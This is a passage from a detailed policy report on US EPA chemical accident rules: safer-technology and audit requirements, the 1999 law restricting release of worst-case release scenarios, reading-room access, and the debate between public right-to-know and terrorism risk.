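A reportable accident is one serious enough to belong in the five-year accident history. EPA's page on the 2019 changes, *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule*, gives security risks, regulatory consistency and cost as the reasons for them.

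A safer-technology analysis considers four kinds of measure in order of preference. The first is inherently safer measures, such as using less of a chemical, replacing it with a less hazardous one or simplifying the process. Passive measures come next, followed by active measures and then procedures. At the warehouse, a smaller tank would be inherently safer, a dike would be passive, the automatic filling valve would be active, and the 85 per cent limit is a procedure.

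The 2024 rule requires the most of three groups of petroleum and chemical manufacturers: those within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride in a process called alkylation, and those that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. They must assess whether inherently safer measures are practicable, and must adopt at least one inherently safer or passive measure or a combination of other measures that is equally protective.

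EPA now says it lacks data showing that these requirements would reduce accidents. In 2019 it found that accident rates in places that already had similar rules were no lower than in the country as a whole. It changed its view of that evidence before the 2024 rule, after New Jersey's environmental agency supplied data on the state's own programme. The relevant industries there had at most two accidents a year, too few to support a conclusion either way. For the 2024 rule, EPA relied instead on case studies, its own technical judgement, and the views of researchers and the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

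EPA's new case against the requirement rests largely on cost. It estimates that the measures would cost $168.7 million a year, while accidents at the affected facilities cost an average of $277.57 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The measures would have to prevent about 60 per cent of those accident costs to pay for themselves, or 75 per cent once the cost of the required studies is included. EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half of the accident costs.

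This is a serious objection, but EPA acknowledges that the accident costs omit some kinds of damage. Ten years of accidents also may not include the kind of rare disaster that the worst-case scenarios describe, and one such disaster could raise the average considerably.

EPA's accident figures support its argument less than its cost figures do. EPA points out that most accidents with off-site effects happened at facilities outside the three groups. But the 662 facilities in those groups had 91 of the 335 accidents, or 27 per cent, while making up less than 6 per cent of registered facilities. That is nearly five times their proportional share, which supports giving them extra attention, although it does not show that the required measures would work.

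EPA's argument about hydrogen fluoride has the same problem. Six of the 43 refineries that use it for alkylation accounted for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs between 2014 and 2023, and EPA infers that most of the others are managing the risk effectively. But when large accidents are rare, a few sites will bear most of the cost in any decade, even if all sites run similar risks. The stronger argument against a general requirement is the expense, because modifying or replacing one of these alkylation units can cost between $50 million and $900 million. EPA also warns that a redesigned process may introduce new hazards.

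The basic audit duty has not changed since 1996. Facilities with Program 2 or 3 processes must check their compliance every three years, correct any deficiencies and keep the two most recent reports. They may use their own staff for the audits. EPA still believes that some facilities audit poorly, but says it has no quantitative evidence that replacing a self-audit with a third-party audit improves compliance. The successful examples it cited in 2022 came from voluntary industry schemes and from government programmes that are not directly comparable. EPA also does not know whether there are enough qualified auditors.

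EPA concludes that requiring an audit after a single accident would reach many facilities that may not need one. It found that 801 facilities had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, and that 65 per cent of them did not have another within ten years. However, the other 35 per cent did, while the number of facilities that had at least one accident between 2014 and 2023 was 757, equal to 6 to 7 per cent of the number registered in 2023. The comparison is rough, since large and complex plants have more opportunities for accidents, but it agrees with EPA's statement that a past accident is one of the best predictors of future ones.

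The first of two options in the 2026 proposal would abolish the audit requirement. The second would apply it after two accidents in five years, collect data on the results, and end it after ten years unless EPA decided to continue it. The second option would also remove a ban on auditors taking a job with the company within two years of the audit. EPA fears that the ban discourages qualified people from doing the audits, but removing it could tempt auditors to please a future employer.

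The data is missing partly because of EPA's reversals. EPA removed the 2017 versions of both requirements before facilities had built up a record under them, and facilities do not have to comply with the 2024 versions until 10 May 2027. Accident statistics up to 2023 therefore could not show whether either requirement works. The lack of data is a fair reason to hesitate before imposing large costs, but it is not evidence that the requirements would fail. Under the proposal, EPA would collect information on the safer designs that companies consider for new processes and why they reject them.

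For existing plants, EPA would rely more on inspections and enforcement. It could still require a safer-technology analysis or an independent audit in particular cases, and it says audits required by past settlements had clear benefits. This approach spares well-run facilities the expense, but EPA must first identify the badly run ones, and it often does so after an accident.

EPA set a deadline of 10 April 2026 for comments on the proposal, which was still pending in late September. The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists no legal deadline for the rulemaking. Unless EPA issues a final rule or changes the date, facilities must be ready to comply with the 2024 requirements in May 2027.

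## How the 1999 law limits release of worst-case scenarios

The Clean Air Act required risk management plans to be available to the public but did not specify how. In its 1996 rule, EPA announced a central electronic system for filing and managing the plans and considered posting them on the Internet. An advisory committee helped the agency design a form that would convert easily into a database. Many committee members recommended online access as the best way to carry out the statute.

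### From an online database to the 1999 Act

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other law enforcement and intelligence agencies objected to posting the worst-case scenarios before EPA had put any plans online, and EPA decided to keep those sections off the Internet. EPA and the Department of Justice explained in April 2000 that the agencies feared someone anywhere in the world could search the scenarios for an American facility to attack, and that nobody would have a record of the search.

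That decision covered only what EPA would post. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, and amendments to it might have required EPA to release the scenarios in electronic form. A single requester could then have posted the whole database.

The U.S. Congress's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) closed that route within weeks of the first filing deadline, 21 June. The Senate passed the bill on 23 June, the House amended it in July, and it became law on 5 August. The "fuels" in its title refers to a separate change, which removed propane and other flammable fuels from EPA's list when a facility burns them as fuel or a retailer holds them for sale as fuel. EPA requires no worst-case scenarios for those fuels, so it has none to publish or withhold.

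### What the Act forbids

The Act restricts off-site consequence analysis (OCA) information. This includes sections 2 to 5 of a filed plan and any electronic database EPA creates from those sections, but not the executive summary.

The restriction applies to "covered persons", who include federal, state and local government employees and people who work for a government's agents or contractors. Anyone affiliated with a body that a state or local government has made responsible for preventing, planning for or responding to chemical releases is also covered. Examples are a volunteer firefighter and a schoolteacher who sits on a local emergency planning committee. The term also includes researchers whom EPA approves to receive the scenarios.

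State and local officials may obtain OCA information for "official use", which means work by a government agency or emergency body that helps prevent chemical accidents or prepare for and respond to them. Official use includes a fire chief reading a scenario to plan an evacuation, but not a council employee looking one up before buying a house. EPA must send each official who receives the information an explanation of official use, with examples, and a notice of the restrictions and penalties.

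The Act exempts OCA information, and any ranking of facilities derived from it, from the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone may still request the rest of a plan.

Covered persons may not disclose OCA information to the public except as the Act or its regulations authorise. The Act also forbids them to disclose any statewide or national ranking of identified facilities derived from it. A list of the hundred plants with the most people living inside their worst-case circles, for example, would save an attacker the work of comparing plants.

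Only wilful violations are crimes. The offence is an infraction, the lowest class of federal offence, punishable by a fine but not imprisonment. Disclosure for each facility is a separate offence, so an official who deliberately disclosed the filed scenarios of 300 plants would commit 300 offences. Total fines on one person or organisation cannot exceed $1 million for violations in a calendar year.

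### Where the ban stops

Under the Act, anyone who is not a covered person may still publish a scenario, including reporters, campaigners and plant managers. Banning private citizens from doing so would have raised harder questions under the First Amendment.

One clause of the 1999 law forbids officials to disclose OCA information "in any form", but a later clause limits the ban to information in the form of a risk management plan or EPA's database. EPA and the Department of Justice concluded that officials may tell the public the individual facts in sections 2 to 5 of a plan but may not hand out or replicate those sections.

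In the example of the invented frozen-food warehouse, a committee member would break the law by photocopying section 2 of the plan for a neighbour, but could legally write the neighbour a letter explaining that a worst-case ammonia release would reach 2 miles and that about 8,800 people live within that distance.

This distinction makes more sense as a precaution against aggregation, the gathering of scattered facts into one searchable source. It looks odd as a restriction on the facts themselves, because a neighbour and an attacker would both care about the 2 miles and not about the layout of the page. A letter about one warehouse does not help anyone compare it with thousands of other facilities. However, the ban slows aggregation without ruling it out, because the Act does not limit how many facilities an official may describe. An official could apparently describe every plant in a state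 in ordinary prose, as long as the result was neither a ranking nor a copy of the filed sections, and a reader could then rank the plants.

Many officials said less than the law allowed. EPA found in 2000 that the penalties were having a "chilling effect". Many state and local officials would not obtain the scenarios or discuss their substance because they feared disclosing something by accident, though accidental disclosure is not a crime.

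If a facility's owner makes its worst-case scenarios available to the public without restriction, officials may distribute them too. The owner must notify EPA, which must keep a public list of such facilities. The Act does not require any owner to publish its scenarios.

The Act overrides state and local laws that conflict with it, but a state may release data on off-site consequences that it collected under its own law. A state that requires its own analysis from the warehouse could post the results online, but officials in a state that relies on the federal filing could not post sections 2 to 5 of that filing.

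### The first year

The Act gave the President one year to assess the risk of posting the scenarios online and the safety benefits of disclosing them, and to issue regulations based on both assessments. If he missed the deadline, the ban on disclosure and the exemption from the Freedom of Information Act would end. Agencies that wanted to keep the scenarios off the Internet therefore had a strong reason to finish the rules on time.

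Almost six months passed before the President delegated the work, on 27 January 2000. The Attorney General assessed the risk, EPA assessed the benefits, and they proposed joint rules in April. They published the final rules on 4 August, at most a day before the deadline. Both the regulations and EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2025) give that date, but EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 statement supporting renewal of the related paperwork, gives 8 August, which would have missed the deadline.

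During that first year, EPA had to give officials the scenarios and the public a version without the names or locations of facilities. Most facilities also had to hold a public meeting within 180 days to discuss what their plans meant for the local area and summarize their scenarios. Facilities could hold joint meetings, and small businesses could post a summary instead. Facilities with only Program 1 processes, whose worst-case releases would reach no homes or other public places, were exempt.

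Each owner had to certify to the director of the FBI that it had held the meeting or posted the summary, and EPA could sue owners who refused. Congress thus restricted what officials could hand out while making companies explain much of the substance to their neighbours. Early indications were that very few people attended the meetings, even when invited individually.

The Act also gave EPA 180 days to set up a system for supplying the scenarios, with facility names, to qualified researchers. Researchers from industry and public interest groups could qualify, but the system had to bar them from sharing the information or posting it online. A researcher could use the scenarios to study, for example, how many people live near the country's ammonia tanks, but could not circulate the filed scenarios behind the result.

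### The August 2000 rules

The regulations are in Part 1400 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000). The version in force on 6 August 2026 shows no amendments since 2000.

Part 1400 requires at least 50 federal reading rooms across the United States and its territories, and the government set up 55. A visitor may read a paper copy of the scenarios and take handwritten notes, but may not remove the copy or reproduce it mechanically. The agencies worried that someone could scan a copy and post it online.

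Section 1400.3(c) limits a visitor to looking up ten facilities per calendar month, and the 2025 Federal Register notice gives the same figure. EPA's February 2026 proposal describes the limit as ten facilities a year. This appears to be a mistake rather than a planned change, because the proposal would amend EPA's accident-prevention rules in Part 68, not Part 1400.

The limit of ten scenarios a month is a much greater obstacle to an individual than to an organised group. One person would need about 96 years to read the scenarios of the 11,510 facilities registered in 2023. A hundred people working together could do it in less than a year, and the Act does not forbid members of the public from combining their notes.

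The monthly limit applies to facilities anywhere in the country. Section 1400.3(d) also lets visitors see the scenarios for any number of facilities in the area of the local emergency planning committee where they live or work, and for any facility outside that area whose vulnerable zone extends into it. A vulnerable zone is the circle around a facility that a worst-case or alternative release could affect, such as the area within 2 miles of the warehouse.

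To use the monthly allowance, a visitor must show government photo identification, sign in, and certify that they have not exceeded the ten-facility limit that month. To see local scenarios, they must sign in and show where they live or work. The agencies expected identity checks to help staff enforce the limit and to deter criminals, who prefer to hide their activities. Reading rooms may keep visitor records for no more than three years.

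Part 1400 authorises and encourages local committees, fire departments and similar agencies to offer easier access by letting anyone read the scenarios for local facilities, without checking identification, limiting how many they read or keeping records. Visitors still may not remove or mechanically copy the pages. State agencies may offer the same access to people who live or work in the area. Under Part 1400, officials may also convey the substance of a scenario in a different format without violating the Act.

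EPA may put some details of the scenarios online. The table divides the warehouse's worst-case entries according to section 1400.5:

| EPA may post | EPA may not post |
|---|---|
| Concentration and physical state of the ammonia | How the release happens |
| Model used: EPA's lookup table | Quantity released: 12,000 pounds |
| Duration: 10 minutes | Release rate: 1,200 pounds a minute |
| Wind speed: 1.5 metres a second | Distance to the endpoint: 2 miles |
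| Atmospheric stability: class F | Residents within that distance: about 8,800 |
| Surroundings: open country | Public and environmental receptors |
| Passive safeguards considered | Any map of the release |

EPA may also post the endpoint used in a flammable chemical's worst-case scenario and the active safeguards considered in alternative scenarios. Residents can learn little about a particular plant from much of this information, because most facilities use the same prescribed weather and release time. The right-hand column lists the entries that would help residents understand the danger.

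Part 1400 also provides for an online system where people could check whether an address might lie inside a vulnerable zone. The system would warn residents without identifying the facility or showing how far its release would travel.

### One resident's routes to a scenario

Suppose a woman lives a mile and a half from the warehouse. She does not know it holds ammonia, but she wants to find out whether a chemical accident could reach her home.

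She can begin by checking her address in EPA's *Vulnerable Zone Indicator System*, a web form that takes a street address. EPA's *Vulnerable Zone Indicator System (Option 2)* also accepts latitude and longitude and offers a reply by e-mail. The result should show that her address might be in at least one vulnerable zone. It will not name the warehouse, though under the 2000 design it directs her to agencies that can help identify it. EPA expects about 322 inquiries a year nationwide.

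To find the name herself, she can try EPA's Public Data Tool, a website that opened in 2024 with most of the unrestricted information from the plans. In 2026 EPA proposed removing the tool's map and limiting searches to a county or facility name. Under the proposal, she could still search her county and find a warehouse that holds ammonia, but the tool does not give the warehouse's worst-case distance.

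The unrestricted executive summary may give her part of the answer, though the owner largely decides how detailed it is. EPA's 2026 list of information for the tool does not include executive summaries, but she can request one from EPA under the Freedom of Information Act.

She can also ask the warehouse for its scenarios, but it may refuse if it hasn't already published them. If it has, she can read the published version or get a copy from an official. EPA's 2024 rule gives people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility a right to request other information about its chemical hazards. EPA now proposes to end that right and rely on the Public Data Tool.

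Her local emergency planning committee may be the most convenient source. It can show her sections 2 to 5, or tell her that the reported distance is 2 miles. Section 1400.6 still authorises committees to do this, although EPA overlooked it in its 2026 proposal and described the scenarios as accessible only in federal reading rooms or through voluntary disclosure by a facility.

Access through a local committee depends on whether the committee is active, has the scenarios and is willing to share them. A 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, roughly a third of the total, that were inactive or whose status was unknown. Even an active committee may not have the scenarios, because it has to request them from EPA in writing. EPA expects only three local committees a year to do so, although others may have obtained them earlier. A member of the public cannot insist that a committee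 obtain or share the scenarios, because Part 1400 encourages local access but does not require it.

During an earlier renewal of the paperwork, EPA contacted several state and local agencies, and none had recorded a visit from the public. This suggests that few residents use the route, though some visits may have gone unrecorded because local agencies don't have to record them.

She might also get the warehouse's results from her state, which may publish them only if it collects its own data on the off-site effects of chemical releases under state law.

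She cannot use some of the routes in the 1999 Act. The compulsory meetings took place more than 25 years ago, and a facility now has to hold a public meeting only after a reportable accident. The researcher scheme is open only to qualified researchers. Congress also told EPA to set up a central database that the public could read but not copy, though Part 1400 only authorises one. EPA does not mention such a database in its 2025 and 2026 accounts of public access.

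A federal reading room is the surest way to see the full scenario, because neither the owner nor the committee has to agree. She has a right to read the warehouse's scenarios there, either as a local facility or as one of her ten for the month. EPA and Department of Justice's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a fact sheet on the rules, explains the procedure. Most rooms require an appointment. To make one, she must call at least three days ahead and give her name, telephone number and the facilities she wants to look up, so she needs to have identified the warehouse already. She then travels to the room, shows her documents, signs in and copies the figures by hand.

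EPA acknowledges that even large states have few reading rooms, generally not close to the communities at risk. It reported 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, an average of 12 a year, but it is unclear whether that count covers every room or only the one at its Washington headquarters, which receives most visitors. EPA expects few visits in future, partly because more people are using an online right-to-know site. The count excludes residents who wanted to see a scenario but did not know about the rooms or could not reach one.

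## The arguments for and against publishing chemical risk information

In April 2000, the government completed the two assessments that the 1999 Act required. The Department of Justice concluded that posting the worst-case scenarios online would increase the risk of attack, and EPA concluded that public disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. Both conclusions could be true, so the assessments did not settle whether to publish the scenarios.

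Both sides still make these arguments, but now about different information. Congress restricted only the off-site consequence analysis (OCA) information in a risk management plan. It did not restrict the rest, such as the names of the chemicals, the accident history and the emergency arrangements. The rules EPA has written and revised since 2017 mostly concern how easily people can get this unrestricted information.

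### The case for publication

On 21 June 2019, a fire and explosions struck a unit that used hydrogen fluoride at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. According to the refinery's risk management plan, a worst-case release of 143,262 pounds over ten minutes could have travelled more than 7 miles and affected over a million people. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026), which twelve environmental, health and community groups submitted to EPA, cites the accident as one in which residents learned of the danger only during the emergency. The groups argue that families need to know beforehand so they can plan how to protect children and relatives.

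One reply is that residents can follow an evacuation order without having studied the scenario if the fire department and the local emergency planning committee have prepared. But Earthjustice cites an EPA survey in which 8.6 per cent of these committees, representing 327 communities, had no emergency response plan.

The Philadelphia figures came from the restricted part of the plan. A local news outlet published them in 2024, five years after the explosion, which was legal because the 1999 Act does not bind the press. Residents could have learned from a public database of unrestricted information that the refinery held hydrogen fluoride, but not that a cloud of it might travel 7 miles. The case is therefore a stronger argument for publishing the scenarios themselves than for the more limited disclosure now in dispute.

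Supporters also argue that publicity prevents accidents. EPA counted about 1,900 serious accidents at covered facilities from mid-1994 to mid-1999, according to its benefit assessment, as summarised in the rules it proposed with the Department of Justice. The accidents caused 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries, forced 221,000 people to evacuate or take shelter, and cost the facilities more than $1 billion in direct damage. EPA's prevention rules let each facility decide how to control its risks, partly because the agency expected the public to read the plans. Residents and reporters would compare plants and ask why the worse one needed so much of a chemical, which would give managers a reason to reduce the hazard beyond what an inspector could demand.

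EPA's main evidence came from the Toxics Release Inventory, its public record of the toxic chemicals that facilities release. Reported emissions had fallen by 43 per cent since 1988, while industrial production had risen by 28 per cent. Some companies appeared to have cut emissions because of bad press, though EPA acknowledged that other factors contributed.

The inventory is an imperfect comparison because it records chemicals that plants actually release, while a worst-case scenario describes an accident that will probably never happen. But the public could track a plant's worst-case distance in a similar way. That distance depends on how much of a chemical the plant stores, not on how well the plant is run, so publishing it would pressure companies to store less of a dangerous chemical but would do little to reward good maintenance.

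EPA thought people needed a complete plan, including the scenarios, to compare the hazards of different facilities. Publishing only the unrestricted sections would provide part of the benefit the agency predicted in 2000.

The remaining argument is about convenience. The roughly 3,200 local committees received about 3,500 requests a year for information on hazardous chemicals, or about one each on average. EPA estimated that people were at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on Scorecard, the Environmental Defense Fund's website, than at information from the committees. Scorecard ranked facilities and explained the health effects of their chemicals, and it drew more than half a million page views a month. Another site offered the same emissions data without that explanation and drew 240,000 searches a year.

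These figures suggest that lack of interest does not explain why so few people visit the federal reading rooms. They do not show how many website visitors then press a company for changes or prepare for an emergency, but people can do neither without first finding the information. Earthjustice notes that EPA accepted much of this argument in 2022, when it called reading rooms and Freedom of Information Act requests insufficient for informing communities.

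Workers also benefit from publication. OSHA's standard already gives them access to their own employer's hazard analyses, but public filings let them see other plants' accident records and check whether a company is reporting its accidents. According to EPA, unions supported the public-access provisions of its 2024 rule, along with state attorneys general, city governments and some industry trade associations.

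### The case for restriction

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) called the risk that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release in the foreseeable future "both real and credible". Terrorists increasingly wanted mass casualties, but chemical and biological weapons were hard to make or obtain. Blowing open a tank of toxic chemicals might look easier, and thousands of such tanks stood near large populations.

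The Department had some evidence of intent. In the previous two years, law enforcement had twice caught domestic terrorist groups plotting to cause releases at American industrial facilities. Abroad, armed forces and terrorist groups had used bombs to cause such releases. But the Department conceded that no criminal or terrorist had yet caused a release from an industrial facility in the United States.

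The plots show that the danger was real, but they are weaker evidence that online publication would add to it. EPA had not posted any worst-case scenarios, so the plotters apparently chose their targets without its database. The Department argued that the database would have made the choice easier and perhaps better, by offering "one-stop shopping" for targets among the 15,000 facilities that had filed plans.

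According to the summary by EPA and the Department of Justice, the Department was most concerned about entries that describe the harm to the community: how far a release would travel, how many residents live within that distance, which schools and other places are there, and any map. These would let someone compare sites and pick the one where an attack would do the most damage. Entries about the release itself, such as the chemical and the quantity, still posed an appreciable risk. Entries about safeguards were the least sensitive, partly because other public sections of the plans already described them.

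The entries at the top of that list are also the ones residents would most want to see. In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and non-profit staff, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) argue that if a release is catastrophic enough to attract terrorists, it is catastrophic enough for people to need to know about it. They quote the Department's own finding that almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, over 7,000 of them, had more than 1,000 people within reach of the release.

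This is a good answer to the claim that the public does not need the information, but the Department of Justice did not make that claim. It objected to anonymous access over the Internet, which it considered incompatible with monitoring. It was also concerned about copying, since nobody could take the information back once someone had posted it.

Monitoring can also deter honest readers. Earthjustice notes that some residents may be wary of contacting a facility directly. A worker's relative, for example, might not want the employer to know who had asked about its accidents, and the 2024 rule requires facilities to keep a record of requests for five years. A government website lets both that relative and someone planning an attack read the information in private.

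Later events support the Department's point about copying. In their comment, Chernila and Pacenza object to EPA taking risk management plans offline in 2025, but they also link to a copy of a Texas facility's plan in their organisation's archive. An agency that publishes something by mistake may be able to make it harder to find, but not to withdraw it.

### The aggregation argument

Much of what an attacker would want to know was public before anyone filed a risk management plan. The Department of Justice accepted this, but argued that collecting the facts in one place makes them more dangerous. This aggregation argument has two parts.

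Someone might be able to work out roughly how far ammonia would travel from one warehouse by combining public records with EPA's published tables. Doing the same for 15,000 facilities would take enormous effort, while sorting a finished database by population would take seconds. The Department believed that turning scattered data into information useful for choosing a target also required some technical background, whereas the filed scenarios present the results so that anyone can understand them.

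EPA agreed with much of this description but drew a different conclusion. EPA and the Department of Justice reported EPA's finding that skilled and motivated people could estimate off-site consequences "with relative ease", while the general public was unlikely to try. If so, secrecy hinders an ordinary resident more than it hinders a capable attacker. It may still stop a less capable attacker, and the Department was concerned that a public database would give such a person useful information.

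How much aggregated data would help an attacker also depends on the attacker's goal. A database of every facility would be most useful to someone far away who wanted the deadliest target and was willing to strike anywhere. It would be of little use to someone who had a grievance against a particular plant, or who had driven past one with large tanks.

Residents also benefit from having the information in one place. Otherwise, a family in a county with hundreds of facilities would have to identify each one and ask it separately. According to Earthjustice, EPA concluded in 2022 that the government should gather the information centrally instead of leaving people to collect it from each facility. A central database makes it easier to compare facilities, both for safety and as potential targets.

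In 2019 EPA extended the aggregation argument beyond the worst-case scenarios. The unrestricted information that its 2017 rule would have made easier to get was already public, but EPA feared that consolidating it might reveal "a more comprehensive picture of the vulnerabilities of a facility". EPA cited the Department's assessment from 2000, but the Department's task under the law was to assess the posting of OCA information, and it was most concerned about the distances and population counts that the 2017 rule left restricted. The Department's reasoning about collecting scattered facts can apply to other data, but its judgement of how serious the danger was does not automatically apply to them.

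### What industry says

Industry's objections go beyond security. In comments on the proposed version of the 2024 rule, industry groups also argued that EPA had no evidence that wider access would work, that the duty would be expensive and duplicate existing right-to-know law, and that the agency had not justified giving access to people within six miles. EPA answered at the time that people need to understand how a facility controls the hazards that could affect them. It had based the six-mile limit on how far most toxic worst-case releases would reach.

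EPA estimated that the 2024 information-sharing duties would cost $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza divide this among the 11,510 facilities registered in 2023 and get $1,112 each, which they call negligible beside the revenues of companies that earn billions. Facilities differ, though, and not every warehouse or farm supplier belongs to a large company. Even so, the cost is too low to be a strong reason for denying access if the information prevents or limits even a few serious accidents. Industry has a better argument when it objects to thousands of facilities having to answer requests separately for information that EPA already holds and could publish once.

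A weaker objection to publication is that it duplicates information people can already request. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act lets people ask their local committee for a facility's chemical inventory and safety data sheets. But EPA describes implementation of the law as uneven across the country, and some local committees are inactive, so residents there may have nobody to ask for information they have a legal right to see.

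### Public access from 2017 to 2026

EPA has written three rules on access to the unrestricted information and proposed a fourth:

| Year | What the rule provides | EPA's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone may ask a facility for information on its chemical hazards, and the facility must answer within 45 days; it must also hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident | Residents and first responders can use the information to protect themselves |
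| 2019 | EPA removes the right to ask but keeps the public meeting | The 2017 rule gave too little weight to security |
| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles may ask, and may receive answers in other languages | Informed communities prepare better, and studies found no link between access and deliberate attacks |
| 2026 (proposed) | EPA publishes a set list of information online, and facilities no longer answer requests | One website is cheaper and treats all facilities alike |

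EPA has twice written a right to request information into its rules, but facilities have not yet had to comply. The 2017 version had compliance dates in 2021 or 2022, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, but EPA rescinded it in December 2019. The 2024 version does not apply until May 2027. These rules therefore provide no evidence yet on whether requests help residents or attackers.

The Public Data Tool operated for about a year. EPA opened the website when it issued the 2024 rule, although the rule did not require one. Users could search most of the unrestricted information from the plans and see the facilities on a map. EPA explained in 2022 that it had been restricting access to its whole database of plans, even though the law restricted only part of it.

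On 30 January 2025 a coalition of industry groups asked EPA to shut the tool down immediately, arguing that it gave the public sensitive security information. EPA removed it in April. Chernila and Pacenza say the administration was complying with the industry request. Earthjustice complains that EPA did not consult the public or give a reasoned explanation. The tool was still offline in May 2026, so a resident near the ammonia warehouse could not use it then to find the facility's name.

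The 1999 Act did not require EPA to remove the tool. Earthjustice argues that two other laws required the agency to keep the information online. The Clean Air Act requires risk management plans to be available to the public. The Freedom of Information Act requires an agency to make a record available electronically once people have requested it three times, and EPA released data from the plans at least 242 times between 2015 and 2022.

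The argument for some form of electronic access is strong, and EPA accepted in 2022 that withholding the data could violate the Freedom of Information Act. The argument that these laws require a map is weaker, because the Clean Air Act does not say how EPA must make the plans available. In April 2026 EPA released a copy of the unrestricted database through its online reading room for Freedom of Information Act records, and Earthjustice's staff downloaded and analysed it. A downloadable database may satisfy the law, but most residents would find it much harder to use than a searchable website.

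That release also weakens the security case for keeping the tool offline, because anyone able to analyse a national database can already obtain one. Without the tool, it is harder for a parent to find out what the plant near a school contains.

Chernila and Pacenza say that the removal left neighbours and first responders without essential information when an explosion occurred at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026. The complaint is fair for neighbours but overstated for first responders, who can get the full plan from EPA, including the worst-case scenarios. They have to request it in writing, however, so they need to get it before an emergency for it to be of much use.

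### The February 2026 proposal

EPA now proposes to bring the tool back and write it into the regulations, while ending the right to ask facilities for information. For each facility, the tool would show the names of the regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, the accident history, scheduled emergency exercises, and emergency response details, including the local committee's telephone number. Users could search only by county or facility name, and there would be no map.

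EPA takes a middle position. It accepts that access helps people prepare, and says it knows of no new data linking the disclosure of sensitive information from the plans to more crime or deliberate chemical releases. It also acknowledges that programmes such as the Toxics Release Inventory already publish facility and chemical information without increasing security risks. It would still remove the map and narrow the search to address security concerns.

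EPA could defend this as a precaution against aggregation, since a national map shows clusters of facilities at a glance, while a county search shows only one area at a time. But the obstacle is small, because a patient person or a short computer program could search every county in turn.

The lost features matter more to a resident. Earthjustice gives the example of Harris County, Texas, which has hundreds of covered facilities. A search there would return a long list of names and addresses that the user would have to map one by one. Large metropolitan areas can also span several counties, and residents near a county line may not think to search the next county. If the ammonia warehouse stood just over the line, a woman living a mile and a half away could search her own county and wrongly conclude that nobody stored ammonia nearby. EPA offers no evidence that the map caused any security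 problem during the year it was online.

The proposal would also end the requirement to provide information in other languages. EPA says that translation could cost a lot without a matching benefit, and it cites a March 2025 executive order that makes English the official language. Earthjustice replies that the order does not require agencies to stop providing translations, and that EPA expects each facility to make only two every five years, at $700 each for simple facilities and $4,500 each for complex ones. This seems a modest price where many neighbours cannot read a safety notice in English, although EPA could translate the website so that each facility would not have to repeat the work.

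EPA asked for comments on two alternatives. The first would keep the reduced tool but leave it out of the regulations. Facilities would still have no duty to answer requests, and EPA could close the website again without changing a rule, as it did in 2025. The second would keep the tool offline permanently, and people would rely again on reading rooms, local officials and Freedom of Information Act requests. This would meet industry's security objections most fully, but EPA concedes that communities and emergency responders might lack critical information.

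The main proposal would give the groups that asked EPA to close the tool much of what they wanted, including an end to individual requests. It would keep the tool open, though, and a later administration would have to amend the regulations before removing it.

Other critics think EPA publishes too little, even though it acknowledges the benefits of publication. Earthjustice argues that the law requires the agency to publish everything in the plans, including the executive summaries, except what the 1999 Act restricts. It also proposes addressing the threat of terrorism by requiring facilities to adopt safer technology, which would make them less attractive targets and make accidents less likely. Where a facility can reduce its hazard, this would avoid the choice between informing residents and keeping information from attackers, but many facilities will still need large quantities of dangerous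 chemicals.

Chernila and Pacenza add that the proposal looks generous only because EPA removed the original tool first. Residents would again have a searchable source of information, but without the map and several of the search options on the site that EPA opened in 2024.

### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much risk of attack a society should accept so that people can learn what is stored near their homes. They also disagree about facts.

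EPA and industry groups disagree about whether disclosure reduces accidents. EPA predicted in 2000 that it would, largely by analogy with the disclosure of toxic emissions, and industry groups answer that the agency has never shown it. Evidence that informed residents prepare better would not show that disclosure reduces accidents. A family that knows when to close its windows may suffer less from a leak, but its knowledge prevents the leak only if it leads someone to change how the plant operates. Either better preparation or fewer accidents could make publication worthwhile, but each benefit needs its own evidence.

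The two sides also disagree about whether aggregation raises the risk of attack. The Department of Justice reasoned from the intentions of terrorists and the usefulness of the data, and did not measure an effect. Its critics point out that 26 years later, EPA still knows of no evidence connecting public access with attacks. This is a substantial reply for chemical names and accident histories, which people have been able to obtain for much of that time. It is weaker for the worst-case distances and populations, which EPA has never posted, because the absence of attacks might partly be a result of withholding them.

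## What is known about disclosure, accidents and attacks

The Department of Justice expected online publication of worst-case scenarios to raise the risk of attack, and EPA expected it to reduce accidents. Since then, researchers have catalogued attacks on chemical facilities, and several organisations have counted accidents. These records give some idea of how often each happens, but testing either prediction also requires comparing facilities, places or periods in which the public knew more with ones in which it knew less.

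### Catalogues of attacks

In *Analysis of physical and cyber security-related events*, Casson Moreno, Reniers and colleagues (2018) collected 300 cases from 1970 to 2017 in which someone deliberately interfered with a plant, pipeline or shipment containing hazardous substances. They searched databases of industrial accidents, terrorism and cyberattacks for words such as "sabotage" and "theft". Terrorism was the most common cause, followed by vandalism and theft. Europe had 44 per cent of the cases and the Americas 26 per cent.

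The events killed 913 people, but few died in the kind of disaster that the Department of Justice feared. Pipeline incidents accounted for 85 per cent of the deaths, including more than 500 in two incidents in Nigeria in 2006 when thieves tried to tap oil. Only seven events in the chemical and petrochemical sector killed anyone.

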